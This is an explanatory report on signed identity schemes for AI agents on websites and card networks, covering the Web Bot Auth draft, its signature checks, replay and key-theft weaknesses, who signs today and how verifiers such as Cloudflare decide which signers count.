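# Signed identity for AI agents on web and payment networks, and whether it exposes agents that do not declare themselves

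## What is a declared agent, and why might an undeclared one stand out?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal through many steps, for example by comparing boots at several online shops and buying a pair. Its operator is the company or person that runs it. Since 2025, web companies and card networks have built schemes that let an agent prove cryptographically which service it belongs to when it visits a website or pays for something.

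An agent is declared if its requests or payments carry such a proof, and undeclared otherwise, whatever the reason. The operator of an undeclared agent may never have heard of the schemes, or may see no benefit in them. An agent is concealed if its operator wants to hide its nature or ownership. Many concealed agents are presumably undeclared, but under this definition a concealed agent could still have a valid signature.

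The schemes exist mainly so that websites and banks can recognise the agents they want to deal with. They might also make undeclared agents conspicuous, if nearly all honest agents declared themselves. But websites can learn little about their visitors, and whether undeclared agents would stand out depends a good deal on that.

### What a website receives

A browser fetches a page by sending the website's server a short text message, a request in the Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP). The sample request in *HTTP Semantics*, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard that defines the protocol, is four lines long. The first line identifies the requested file, hello.txt. The other three lines are headers, each with a name and a value. "Host" names the site, "Accept-Language" lists the languages the sender prefers, and "User-Agent" gives the name and version of the program that sent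 the request, here a command-line download tool called curl. The server also receives the sender's IP address, the numerical network address to which it returns the page.

Each web request is independent of the others, and nothing in it shows whether a person is present. The IETF's HTTP standard uses "user agent" (an older term, unrelated to AI) for any program that starts a request, and its examples include light bulbs and household appliances. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, writes in *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) that web clients are unauthenticated by default and that a server usually cannot know whether a page it has sent is being read by one person or archived by a program.

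Automated visitors to websites include crawlers, scripted bots and AI agents. A crawler follows links and copies the pages it finds, to build a search index or train an AI model. A scripted bot repeats steps that a programmer fixed in advance, such as reloading a ticket page every minute. An AI agent chooses its next step based on the result of the last one. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, distinguishes agents from ordinary software by this ability.

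Published statistics often count these kinds together. Many counts of "AI agents" include ChatGPT-User, which Akamai's *AI Pulse Circadian Rhythms Reveal AI Bot Behavior* classes as a fetcher, a program that grabs a page in real time because somebody asked a chatbot a question. HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025) points out that AI companies' crawlers and scrapers do not themselves run on AI.

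### Names that anyone can copy

The oldest way for a program to identify itself is the User-Agent header, but the sender can put any text in it. The IETF discourages programs from using each other's names but cannot prevent it. Few websites check whether the name is real. DataDome, which sells bot detection, sent requests with a copied ChatGPT-style User-Agent to nearly 700,000 websites. According to its *AI Agent Detection*, 79.7% of the sites let the requests through without a block or a challenge.

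Robots.txt, a file in which a site lists by name which crawlers may read which pages, relies on the same header. Each crawler picks its own name and looks up its own rules, so the file restricts only crawlers whose operators choose to comply. Koster, Illyes and colleagues write in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the standard for the file, that the rules "are not a form of access authorization."

*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that the name a program gives can be a poor guide to which program it is. The researchers built 20 websites about invented people and companies and gave every distinct visitor a slightly different version, so that one visitor might read that Alice came from New York and another that she came from Los Angeles. Two months later they asked 22 AI chatbots about the sites. Eighteen repeated details that the researchers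 could trace to a particular visitor, and six of those repeated details that the sites had given only to visitors with the User-Agent of an ordinary browser. One of the six, Kimi, appeared to draw on visits made under many different browser names.

Not all of this traffic is necessarily disguised. Meunier and Major (2026) note in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an automated client may run on a real browser engine and present itself as that browser so that pages display properly. Even so, a site that sorts visitors by the names they give would have classified all of this traffic as human. The experiment covers page-fetching by chatbots, not agents that click and buy.

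IP addresses are harder to fake, because a sender that forges its address never receives the reply. Many operators therefore publish the addresses their crawlers use, and a site can check a visitor's address against the list. But Google refreshes its lists daily, according to PPC Land's *Google updates crawler verification processes with daily IP range refreshes*, so a site that copied the list last month may turn away the real crawler. Other operators leave their lists incomplete. Many rent machines from a cloud company, which owns the address and may assign it to another customer the next week. A small operator could buy its own block of addresses, but Meunier and Major describe that as expensive and slow, and the block may come with a bad reputation from its previous owner.

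Some agents have no list of addresses to publish. An agent that runs on the user's own device uses the user's address. DataDome also describes a case in which a single prompt to the chatbot Grok produced requests from 12 addresses, some belonging to home internet providers.

Reverse DNS refines the address check. The Domain Name System (DNS) is the internet's directory of names and addresses, and a reverse lookup goes from an address to a name. Google tells site owners to look up the name behind the visitor's address, check that it ends in a Google domain such as googlebot.com, then look up that name and check that it leads back to the same address. The second lookup matters because whoever controls an address can attach any name to it, including Google's, but only Google can make a Google name point to an address. The full check is hard to cheat, but it suits companies that run their own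 networks. For a rented machine, the lookup typically returns the cloud company's name, which doesn't identify the tenant.

Most of the available figures on how often impostors use the names of AI crawlers and agents come from companies that sell protection against impersonation. In February 2026, DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* (2026) counted 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of Meta's crawler, Meta-ExternalAgent, and 7.9 million that falsely used ChatGPT-User. PerplexityBot had the highest rate of fraud, at nearly 2.4% of requests under that name. HUMAN Security, another vendor, studied 16 crawlers over two weeks in July 2025 and found fraud rates of 5.7% overall and 16.5% for ChatGPT-User.

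Those rates are far apart, but they come from different customers and months, and probably from different tests for a fake. Almost all of the supposed fakes of ChatGPT-User in the July data came from the same Microsoft cloud network that the real fetcher uses, but from addresses just outside the ranges OpenAI had published. HUMAN Security interprets this as careful mimicry, but a genuine machine that OpenAI had not yet listed would look identical. The three sample addresses in its account also all end in .0, as addresses do after logging software blanks the last part for privacy, so some of these requests may have been real. However, the suspect traffic held steady at about two million requests a day while the verified traffic rose and fell with use, which suggests a separate source.

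Academic evidence suggests a lower rate of impersonation, though from a much smaller sample. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) examines visits to one institution's websites. If a bot sends over 90% of its traffic from one network, the paper treats visits under that bot's name from unusual networks as probable fakes. Eighteen well-known bots had such visits, most of them fewer than five on average. The institution's own filters may have already removed other impostors. Impersonation does happen, but its scale is uncertain, and all of these counts mainly cover crawlers and fetchers.

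### Signatures

An operator needs a proof of the agent's identity that only the operator can produce and anyone can check. A password sent with every request would not meet this need. The operator would have to agree on a password with each website, and there are far too many websites for that. Any site that holds the password could also leak it or use it to pose as the agent.

Public-key signatures do this with two linked keys, a private key that the operator keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. Suppose a shopping service uses a toy version of RSA, one of the older methods, with (33, 3) as its public key and 7 as its private key. Its agent has to send a message asking for a pair of boots.

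1. The agent's software boils the message down to a number by a fixed public recipe, called a hash. Say the result is 5.
2. It raises 5 to the power of the private key, 7, which gives 78,125, and keeps the remainder after division by 33. The remainder is 14. That is the signature, and it travels with the message.
3. The website raises 14 to the power of 3, from the public key, which gives 2,744, and takes the remainder after division by 33. The remainder is 5.
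4. The website hashes the message it received. If it also gets 5, the signature is valid.

If someone had altered the message on the way so that its hash came to 6, the two numbers would not match and the check would fail. The website cannot sign anything in the service's name because it does not have the private key, 7. With numbers this small it could work out the key, because 33 is 3 times 11 and the private key can be calculated from those factors. Real RSA keys use numbers of 600 digits or more, which are too large to factor in practice. Newer methods use different arithmetic but still sign with a private key and check with a public one.

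A successful check proves that someone who holds the private key signed this exact message, but not who that is. To tie the key to a name, the operator has to publish the public key somewhere only it controls, such as an address on its own website. Web Bot Auth, the draft internet standard for signing automated clients' requests, works this way. Even then, a valid signature proves only where the message came from, not that the operator is honest.

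### Cards and their substitutes

Shops and banks face a similar problem when an agent pays. In a card purchase, the cardholder gives the card number to the merchant, which sends it with the amount to its own bank. That bank forwards the request over a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuing bank, which gave the cardholder the card. The issuing bank approves or declines the purchase, and its response returns by the same route within seconds, while the money is transferred later.

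Nothing in that chain was designed to record whether a person or a program filled in the checkout form. An agent that types its user's card number into the form sets off much the same messages as the user would. South describes this as a general weakness, since agents' actions are now often indistinguishable from their users', which leaves gaps in accountability when something goes wrong.

The card industry already had a tool it could adapt, called tokenisation. An ordinary card number works at almost any shop, so a stolen one is valuable. Tokenisation replaces it with a token, a substitute number that works only within set limits, such as from one phone or at one merchant. The network can translate the token back into the real number, but a thief who copies the tokens stored by a shop cannot spend them elsewhere. Phone wallets have used tokens for more than a decade.

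Because these limits tie a token to one phone, the issuing bank also knows that a payment with that token came from that phone and not from the plastic card. An agent token works the same way for software. The network issues a substitute number for one agent to use, so a payment with that number is labelled as an agent's.

### The baseline idea

A missing signature does not single anyone out today, because people's browsers do not sign their requests and neither do most programs. The idea that undeclared agents would stand out therefore applies to a future in which honest agents routinely sign theirs.

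The strongest form of the argument that signatures expose undeclared agents is that they help a website or bank sort its visitors. It can rule out agents with valid signatures, because it can contact a known service if one of them misbehaves, and people, because they do not behave like software. The remaining activity looks like an agent's but carries no proof of where it came from. Once honest agents sign, that remainder should be small, perhaps small enough for somebody to check each case.

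The idea allows for dishonest agents that sign and honest ones that don't. A flag leads to a check rather than a ban, so a mistaken flag only inconveniences an innocent visitor. The number of unsigned agents might also shrink, since honest operators whose agents keep getting flagged have a reason to start signing. Cloudflare observes that some large operators already identify themselves because they value predictable access more than anonymity. Each operator that does so leaves fewer honest unsigned agents for a concealed agent to blend in with.

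Signing can expose undeclared agents only if the signing rate is high, meaning that most of what honest agents do carries a valid signature. Observers must also be able to recognise an unsigned agent without mistaking too many people for software. Finally, a concealed agent must have no easy way to sign, because a valid signature would remove it from the unsigned group along with the honest agents.

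## How does an agent sign a web request?

Web Bot Auth applies public-key signatures to ordinary web requests. The current draft is by Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google. An IETF working group issued it on 1 September 2026 as its first version, so details may still change.

The Web Bot Auth draft builds on a more general standard, *HTTP Message Signatures*, by Backman, Richer and Sporny. *HTTP Message Signatures* defines how to sign chosen parts of any web message, but leaves each application to decide which parts must be signed and where a recipient finds the keys. Web Bot Auth specifies both for automated visitors. The verifier, which checks the signature, can be the website itself or a company that filters its traffic.

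### What the agent signs

An agent can't just sign the exact bytes of a request, because they may change on the way to the website. Many requests pass through proxies, intermediate servers that forward them, and HTTP allows proxies to reorder headers or convert the message to another version of the protocol. These changes preserve the request's meaning but would change its hash, so a genuine signature would fail.

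The agent's software therefore signs a short text, the signature base, which it composes from selected parts of the request.

1. It picks the parts to cover. Web Bot Auth requires either the name of the receiving site, called the authority, or the full address of the page. It also requires a header called Signature-Agent, which gives the web address where the operator publishes its keys.
2. It adds some facts about the signature itself, such as the time of signing and the key it used.
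3. It writes all of this out line by line in a fixed format. The result is the signature base.
4. It signs the signature base with the private key.
5. It sends the request with three extra headers. Signature-Agent holds the address of the keys, Signature-Input lists the covered parts in order, and Signature holds the signature.

The verifier uses the list in Signature-Input to rebuild the signed text from the request it received. If a proxy has changed a part that the signature does not cover, the check still succeeds. This is convenient when the proxy is honest, but an attacker can also change those parts without causing the check to fail.

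### A worked example

The draft contains test vectors, sample requests with known correct signatures that programmers can use to test their software. In one, an agent whose keys are at signature-agent.test sends a request to example.com and signs it with Ed25519, a newer method than RSA with much shorter keys.

The signature base has three lines. The first is `"@authority": example.com`. The @ marks a value that the software works out from the request as a whole, as opposed to one that it copies from a header. The second line begins with `"signature-agent";key="agent2"` and gives the address of the keys. The label "agent2" shows which signature the address belongs to, in case the request has several. The third line begins with `"@signature-params"`, repeats the list of covered parts, and then gives these parameters:

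| Parameter | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| created | 1735689600 | The time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970. This is midnight UTC on 1 January 2025. |
| keyid | poqkLGiymh... (43 characters) | The thumbprint of the public key, which is a hash of the key |
| alg | ed25519 | The signature method |
| expires | 4889289600 | The time after which verifiers should reject the signature, here in December 2124 |
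| nonce | n9p433xm... (88 characters) | A random value for use in one signature only |
| tag | web-bot-auth | The purpose of the signature, so that verifiers can tell it from signatures made for other applications |

Web Bot Auth requires four of these (created, expires, keyid and tag). The nonce and the name of the method are optional.

The agent's software signs the three lines with its private key, using Ed25519. The signature is 64 bytes long and appears in the Signature header as 88 characters beginning with RdNFx5Bj. Because the first line names example.com, the signature is not valid at any other site. The signed text also includes the parameters, so nobody can give an old signature a later expiry date.

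The example signature lasts almost 100 years only so that the example does not go out of date. Meunier and Major recommend that real signatures last no more than 24 hours. An earlier version of the draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier, 2025), gave its sample signatures a lifetime of one hour.

### How the verifier checks it

1. The verifier reads the three headers, confirms that the tag is web-bot-auth and checks the dates.
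2. It reads the address in Signature-Agent. If it has no stored keys for that address, it fetches the operator's key directory, a small public file that lists the operator's current public keys. By default the file sits at a standard location on the operator's site.
3. It picks the key whose thumbprint matches the keyid.
4. It composes the signature base from the request it received and runs the Ed25519 check with the public key.

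The verifier has to fetch the directory over TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses. TLS also authenticates the server, which confirms that the keys came from signature-agent.test. The verifier must not follow a redirect to another address.

The thumbprint is a hash of the key, so a verifier can recompute it and catch a mislabelled entry. One of the draft's sample directories would fail this check because it lists the test key under a different thumbprint from the one in the worked example.

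Fetching the directory for every request would be slow, so verifiers keep a copy for as long as the operator's server permits, which is one day in the draft's example. A busy site can also check one signature and then give the agent a temporary pass, like a login cookie, for its next requests. The site then has fewer signatures to check, but someone could steal the pass.

The fetch is risky for the verifier because a stranger chooses the address. That address could lead to an enormous file, or to a machine inside the verifier's network that outsiders cannot normally reach. Meunier and Major advise verifiers to limit the size and duration of each fetch and to refuse private network addresses.

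Not all existing verifiers follow the current draft. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth*, its documentation for operators, dates from 27 August 2026 and describes a verifier built on earlier versions. This verifier accepts only a plain address in Signature-Agent, not the labelled form, so a request laid out like the worked example would fail at Cloudflare. The September draft allows verifiers to accept the plain form but tells agents to send the labelled one. An operator whose agent visits Cloudflare's customers therefore has to depart from the draft or fail the check.

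### Why the address identifies the agent

A website that trusts an agent needs some way to recognise it next time. Careful operators replace their keys regularly, in case someone has stolen one, so a website that identified an agent by its key would fail to recognise it after each replacement.

Web Bot Auth identifies an agent by the address from which the verifier fetched the key. To change keys, the operator adds the new key to its directory, leaves the old one until it expires, and then removes it. The address stays the same, so websites can keep any permissions or limits they have attached to it.

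A sender can put any address in the header, so the address proves nothing until the verifier has looked it up. A verifier that cannot reach the directory and has no stored copy can still check the signature if it has the key from another source. However, it can then attribute the request only to whoever holds that key, and it will not recognise the agent after the agent changes keys.

The verifier also has to store each key together with the address where it is published. Suppose an honest shopping service publishes its keys at bootfinder.example, and an impostor controls impostor.example.

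1. The impostor publishes a key at impostor.example and sends a correctly signed request. The verifier fetches the key and stores it.
2. The impostor signs a second request with the same key, but puts bootfinder.example in Signature-Agent.
3. A verifier that files keys by thumbprint alone finds the key in its store. The signature is mathematically valid, so the verifier credits the request to bootfinder.example.

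Bootfinder could not detect or stop this. The verifier never contacts Bootfinder's directory, so changing the keys there would have no effect. A verifier that stores keys by both address and thumbprint would find no entry for this key at bootfinder.example. It would then fetch Bootfinder's directory, fail to find the key there, and refuse to attribute the request to Bootfinder.

The impostor could also copy Bootfinder's public key into its own directory. It could not sign anything with that key, but it might try to register the key with a verifier as its own. To prevent this, the server that hosts a directory can sign its response with every key listed there to prove it has the private keys. Meunier and Major recommend this, and Cloudflare requires it from operators that register. The draft also requires this proof before a verifier that gets keys from somebody else's list can credit requests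 to the original address.

Operators can publish their keys outside the standard location on a site, but this is weaker evidence of who controls the keys. The standard location is reserved for whoever runs the domain, while an ordinary page on a file-hosting site might belong to any of its users.

### Replayed signatures

A valid signature does not prove that whoever signed the request also sent it. Anyone who obtains a signed request can copy its three headers onto their own request. This is called a replay attack, and it would let an undeclared agent pass as a declared one without a key.

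If the signature covers only the authority and the address of the keys, copied headers work for any request to the same site until the signature expires. Suppose the agent in the worked example was reading a product page. Someone with a copy of its headers could download the rest of the catalogue or post a fake review, and example.com would attribute those requests to signature-agent.test.

TLS encrypts requests in transit, so an eavesdropper on the same Wi-Fi network would not see the headers. But a proxy that decrypts traffic would see them, and so would the company that hosts the website. The headers might also end up in server logs.

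Agents can limit the damage by signing more of the request, such as the page's path and the method, which distinguishes reading a page from submitting a form. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* describes a request from OpenAI's agent whose signature covered both. The draft recommends this but does not require it. But a signature over the full address breaks if a proxy reorders the search terms at the end. Newer versions of HTTP can also send a repeated header once per connection and then refer back to it, so a reused signature takes less data to send than a fresh one. Meunier and Major think the saving is not worth the risk.

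An attacker could still resend an identical request, but a verifier that stores every nonce can reject any that has already been used. All of the verifier's servers have to share those records, and they have to check and record each nonce in a single step, or two copies that arrive together could both get through. In 2025 Meunier advised agents to include a nonce in every signature, but the September 2026 draft does not itself add this advice.

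Cloudflare recommends that agents send a nonce but does not check it. It relies instead on short signature lifetimes, and suggests that a minute is often enough. That is far safer than the 24 hours the draft permits, although a program could still replay a request many times in a minute.

Checking nonces would not stop every replay. *Replay attacks on HTTP Signatures*, Hoyland and Patton's presentation to the IETF working group, describes a website that uses two cloud providers, A and B. An agent sends a signed request to A, and A dishonestly forwards a copy to B. B accepts the copy because the providers don't share their records and B has never seen the nonce. If the website charged agents $0.02 per request, A could use this method to run up the bill for the agent's operator.

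Their remedy is to tie each signature to one TLS connection. The two ends of a connection can derive a random 32-byte value that nobody else knows, and the agent would include that value in what it signs. A's connection to B has a different value from the agent's connection to A, so the copied signature would fail. An honest agent's signature would also fail if the agent were behind a proxy that opens its own connection to the website.

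Patton (2025) told the IETF's HTTP group that he and Hoyland were concerned that the existing mechanism "may be insufficient for the security of the use case." The September 2026 draft leaves TLS connections as they are instead of adopting their remedy. It advises proxies not to replay signatures, but a dishonest proxy can ignore that advice.

### Message bodies and stolen keys

When an agent submits a form, the request body usually contains the details. A Web Bot Auth signature does not cover the body by default, so a malicious proxy could change an order from one pair of boots to ten and the signature would still be valid.

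To protect the body, the agent can put a hash of it in another header, Content-Digest, and cover that header with the signature. Backman and colleagues point out that the verifier then has to compare the hash with the actual body as well as check the signature, because otherwise an attacker could replace the body and leave the hash unchanged.

Meunier and Major chose not to require a hash of the request body because most automated requests only fetch pages and have no body. Requiring one would also force agents to hold a whole upload in memory before sending it. Making the hash optional is reasonable for crawlers but less so for agents that buy things, since their most consequential instructions are likely to be in the body.

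A stolen private key is a more serious problem, because the thief can sign anything. The operator can remove the key from its directory, but it can't alert verifiers that have a stored copy, and they will accept the key until they next refresh the directory. If the directory allows storage for a day, as in the draft's example, a thief could keep using the key for up to a day after its removal. Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only measure that works faster. Short lifetimes limit the use of captured signatures, but they do little against a thief who can sign new requests with current dates.

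Verifiers also have to distinguish a removed key from a broken directory. A verifier discards its copy of a key if the directory loads and the key is missing, but it has to keep the copy if the directory fails to load. Otherwise, a brief fault on an operator's server could disable that operator's agents everywhere.

### What the check leaves open

According to the draft, a signature is no evidence of who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request, even if the signature is fresh, covers the whole request and was made with a key that nobody has stolen. It also does not show that the address belongs to the well-known company its name suggests.

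Anyone who controls a domain can publish a key and produce valid signatures within minutes. An operator with a bad reputation can move to a new address. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest operators that want websites to recognise them. A concealed agent can therefore sign its requests too, although a website may give little weight to an unfamiliar address.

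The signature does not identify the agent's user either. The draft advises operators not to tie a key to an individual, since websites could then use it to track that person.

### Verified, invalid and unverified

A check has three possible results. The request is verified if the signature and key pass every test, and invalid if a test fails, for instance because the signature has expired or someone has altered a signed part of the request. It is unverified if the verifier lacks the information to decide, perhaps because the directory is offline or the key is unknown.

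When a website can't verify a request, Meunier and Major suggest that it treat the result as one clue among others and fall back on its older checks, such as IP addresses and reverse DNS. Counting unverified requests as failures would be simpler, but a fault in one operator's directory could then get its honest agents blocked at many sites at once. Counting them as successes would be worse, since an impostor could pass by naming an address that doesn't work.

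AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses four labels in its traffic filter. "Verified" and "invalid" correspond to the draft's terms. "Expired" means the agent signed with an expired key, which would be invalid under the draft, and "unknown_bot" means the key is not in the directory, which would be unverified. Cloudflare's test page is less precise because it returns the same error code for an unknown key as for a known key whose signature fails.

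A request with no signature at all falls outside this scheme, and the draft draws no conclusion about who sent it.

### How a website asks for a signature

A website that receives an unsigned request can ask the sender to try again with a signature. It refuses the request with the code 403 ("forbidden") and adds an Accept-Signature header, which lists the parts that the signature should cover and can include a nonce chosen by the website. An agent that supports the mechanism then signs a new request that includes the nonce.

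The same method works against replays. If a signature or nonce turns up too often, the website can respond with code 429 ("too many requests") and ask for a new signature, which someone who has only copied an old one cannot produce. However, a dishonest cloud provider in Hoyland and Patton's scenario could presumably forward the website's request to the real agent and use the agent's answer.

The sender can ignore the request for a signature, and an ordinary browser would have no key to sign with. A person who received the 403 response would see an error page, so websites would probably send it only to visitors they already suspect of being automated. The mechanism lets a willing agent declare itself, but a refusal to sign would look the same from a concealed agent as from a person's browser.

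### Two signatures on one request

Some agents work through a remote browser, which runs on another company's servers. The draft allows both the agent's operator and the browser company to sign the request. In its example, an agent belonging to Alice signs the method, the site, the path and the address of its own keys. The remote browser then uses its own key to sign the same parts, along with the address of its own keys and all three of the agent's signature headers. The website checks each signature separately, using the signer's key directory.

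The browser's signature has to cover every part of the request that the agent signed, because the bytes of the agent's signature do not by themselves show which message they belong to. If the browser signed only those bytes, an attacker could move them to a different message and make it look as though the browser had forwarded it. If the browser has to change something the agent signed, such as the path, the agent's signature no longer matches. The browser must then leave the agent's signature out of its own and sign only the request it is sending.

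Two valid signatures prove that the browser company forwarded a request containing the agent's signature, but not that Alice's agent authorised the company to act for it. Meunier and Major leave that question to a separate document. The agent can sign only the requests it knows about in advance. A browser typically sends dozens more to load the images and scripts on a page, and those would presumably carry only the browser company's signature.

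Cloudflare's verifier cannot process the draft's two-signature format because it does not support the labels that link each signature to its address. Cloudflare is experimenting with a simpler approach, in which an intermediary it trusts names the operator in the Forwarded header, for example as "openai". The website then relies on the intermediary's statement, without proof from the operator's own key.

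## Who signs today, and who decides which signers count?

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth on 15 May 2025 and was accepting signatures by July, before the IETF had a working group for it. The IETF approved the group's charter on 23 October 2025, and the group adopted Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September 2026. In *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, Rijo (2026) notes that the group spent about ten months without a document of its own while companies were already using the protocol.

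### The signers

The first signer was Cloudflare's Browser Rendering, a remote browser that developers rent. In August 2025 Cloudflare announced that it would recognise four outside agents by their signatures. Lee's *The age of agents* lists them as ChatGPT agent, Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block. Larger companies later began signing, some only partially.

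| Signer | Earliest public sign of it | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Browser Rendering (Cloudflare) | May 2025 | Signs as a matter of course |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Signs its outgoing requests |
| Browserbase, Anchor Browser, Goose | August 2025 | Browserbase sells signed browsers as a separate offer; no details for the others |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | By February 2026 | Signs browser traffic with one key for the whole service |
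| Google-Agent | May 2026 | Signs a subset of requests |
| Muse and Meta-WebIndexer (Meta) | About 12 October 2026 | Signs a "relatively small number" of requests |

Google uses the name Google-Agent for its agents that browse on users' behalf. It calls its signatures experimental and advises websites to keep IP addresses and reverse DNS as their main checks.

Meta has not announced that it signs requests. Its personal agent, Muse, has browsed and shopped for people in the United States since September 2026. Jérôme Segura, who heads threat research at DataDome, noticed that some requests from Muse and from Meta-WebIndexer, a search crawler, had begun to carry signatures. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reports that Segura thinks Meta is testing the protocol and signing more requests. At the end of October, Meta's public documentation still described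 only the IP address check.

Browserbase rents remote browsers to developers, and its reasons for signing are commercial. The company explains in *Showing up on the web with agent identity* that it used to present its product as stealth, making each session look enough like a person's to pass a site's checks. It now prefers the word "identity". Its "Verified" browsers keep the same appearance between sessions and also carry a signature. The techniques for looking consistent are much the same as before, so a company can sell signatures and a convincing browser together.

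Several well-known agents are not in the table because they run in a browser on the user's own device. According to PPC Land's *AI agent traffic dips in May but blocking rates keep climbing*, the agentic browsers Comet and Atlas present themselves as ordinary browsers, and Anthropic's Claude extension presents itself as Chrome.

### How much agent traffic is signed?

Nobody has published the share of agent traffic that carries a valid signature. Segura gave no count or percentage for Meta. He also wrote DataDome's report on the third quarter of 2026, but Pogorelec's (2026) account of it, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, doesn't include the share of signed traffic either. Cloudflare is probably in the best position to measure this share, since it checks signatures across its network and publishes traffic charts for individual agents. But its July 2026 review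 of the year, *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear), breaks crawler traffic down by purpose, not by signature.

In February 2026, DataDome found that 80% of AI agents fail to identify themselves properly, a figure it repeats in *Agentic threats and industry trends defining 2026 so far* (2026). Each agent counts equally, so an obscure one has as much weight as ChatGPT's. The remaining 20% is not necessarily the share that signs, because DataDome also accepts published IP ranges and reverse DNS as proper identification, and some of those agents may never sign anything.

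Traffic shares allow a rough estimate. HUMAN Security counts the agent requests that reach the websites it protects, and Rijo (2026), in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*, reports its figures for October 2026:

- Muse: 59%
- ChatGPT Agent: 15.9%
- Codex Browser, an OpenAI browser for developers: 8.8%
- Codex extension for Chrome: 5.2%
- Comet: 3.6%

If ChatGPT Agent signed everything, Muse signed almost nothing and no other agent signed, the signing rate would be about 16%. If the company behind Muse decided to have it sign everything too, that decision alone would raise the rate to about 75%.

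The signing rate can also fall while signing spreads. ChatGPT Agent accounted for 28.5% of requests in September. Its traffic grew by 44% in October, but Muse grew so much faster that ChatGPT Agent's share fell by almost half. On the same assumptions, the signing rate fell with it, even though Meta began to sign that month.

The estimate relies on guesses about which agents sign, and it covers only one vendor's customers. DataDome's numbers differ somewhat. In September, Muse produced 33% of the agentic browser requests on DataDome's network, and ChatGPT's cloud browser produced more. HUMAN Security can also count only the agents it recognises, so its total omits unsigned agents that pass for people, which makes the estimate too high.

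A future figure for "signed AI traffic" could easily mislead, because it depends heavily on which requests are included in the total. DataDome counted nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter, but half came from two Meta crawlers. Agentic browsers sent 58.2 million requests in September, well under 1% of a typical month's total. If Meta signed all of Meta-WebIndexer's requests, the signed share of DataDome's total would jump even if no more shopping agents signed.

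### Getting onto Cloudflare's list

A valid signature from bootfinder.example shows which address published the key, but the operator of the website receiving it may never have heard of Bootfinder. Most operators let the company that filters their traffic decide whether to accept the signer. Cloudflare's list of recognised bots has the widest reach, because more than 20% of the web and 36% of the most-visited websites use its network, according to Weiss and colleagues.

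Cloudflare originally had one programme for verified bots, such as crawlers that a single company directs. In August 2025 it added another for signed agents. An agent could join if end users generally directed it, its platform signed its requests, and it complied with Cloudflare's policy. The division depended on who controlled the traffic. Cloudflare's URL Scanner, for example, runs on Browser Rendering but has its own signature and purpose, so it counted as a verified bot. Browser Rendering itself did not, because its customers decide what it does.

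Cloudflare has since replaced this arrangement with a single status, Verified, for bots and agents it has approved. The status is different from the result of checking one signature, and a signature is neither necessary nor sufficient to earn it. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* sets two conditions. The operator must identify its bot reliably, through a Web Bot Auth signature, reverse DNS, or a published list of IP addresses together with a stable User-Agent. The bot must also behave well, which includes obeying robots.txt, keeping its request rate reasonable and not evading website owners' preferences.

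An operator applies to Cloudflare through a form and includes the address of its key directory if it wants Cloudflare to recognise its signatures. Cloudflare decides whether to approve the application and now shows rejected applicants the reason on their dashboard. Previously, it told them to ask its support staff. It labels approved bots either "Direct", which means that only the operator can send requests as that bot, or "Intermediary", which means that many end users can, as with ChatGPT agent.

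Cloudflare can withdraw the status if, for example, a bot's traffic does not match its stated purpose or its operator leaves a security hole unpatched. Under the newest version of the policy, Cloudflare may also revoke the status of everything an organisation runs if the organisation repeatedly fails to identify its agents consistently, or follows the rules with one bot while breaking them with another. A company that signs for its shopping agent but hides a scraper would therefore risk the shopping agent's status. This penalty matters to a large company with several useful bots, but means little to an operator that has never applied for the status.

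Lee and Becker explain in *Your site, your rules* that Cloudflare gave Verified bots automatic access until July 2026. It still blocks non-Verified bots by default, but a Verified bot now gets in only if the website allows its category, such as search or agents. For domains that joined Cloudflare from 15 September 2026, the default settings allow search crawlers but block agents on pages that display advertisements. Unless the owner changes those settings, an agent that signs and passes Cloudflare's review can lose access to a page that an unrecognised agent can still read.

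### Registries and other verifiers

The working group has not settled how websites should find out which signers exist. On 30 October 2025, Cloudflare published a proposed registry format with the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore team. A registry would be a curated list of key directories. A website could use a list from a curator it trusts instead of learning of each operator separately, and several curators could publish competing lists. The proposal has less standing than the signing protocol. A 2026 scheme for charging agents for access, *terms.txt*, cites the registry format as Meunier's individual draft of June 2026 and the protocol as a working group draft.

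For now, each verifier has its own arrangements. Akamai classes a request with a valid signature as coming from a validated bot (Chokshi, 2025, *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication*). Its customer then chooses whether to allow, challenge, delay or block it.

Fingerprint, which identifies devices for fraud teams at more than 6,000 companies, launched its own group of signed agents in February 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Identity intelligence firm Fingerprint launches AI agent signature ecosystem for the web* (2026) lists the first partners as OpenAI, AgentCore, Browserbase and Manus, an agent company that Meta bought in 2025. OpenAI, AgentCore and Browserbase also work with Cloudflare, and Chokshi names OpenAI and AgentCore among Akamai's partners. This overlap may only mean that few companies sign yet, but it gives an early signer an advantage with every verifier at once.

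There are also smaller verifiers, such as Edge Network's *Verified agents*, which lets any website forward a request's signature headers to a checking service and get back the signer's domain. The sample code sends verified agents to a part of the site built for programs, lets in other visitors who score as human, and blocks the rest, described in a code comment as "automation that refused to identify itself". This goes further than the idea that unsigned agents would stand out, since it blocks them outright instead of checking them further.

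### Are a few companies becoming gatekeepers?

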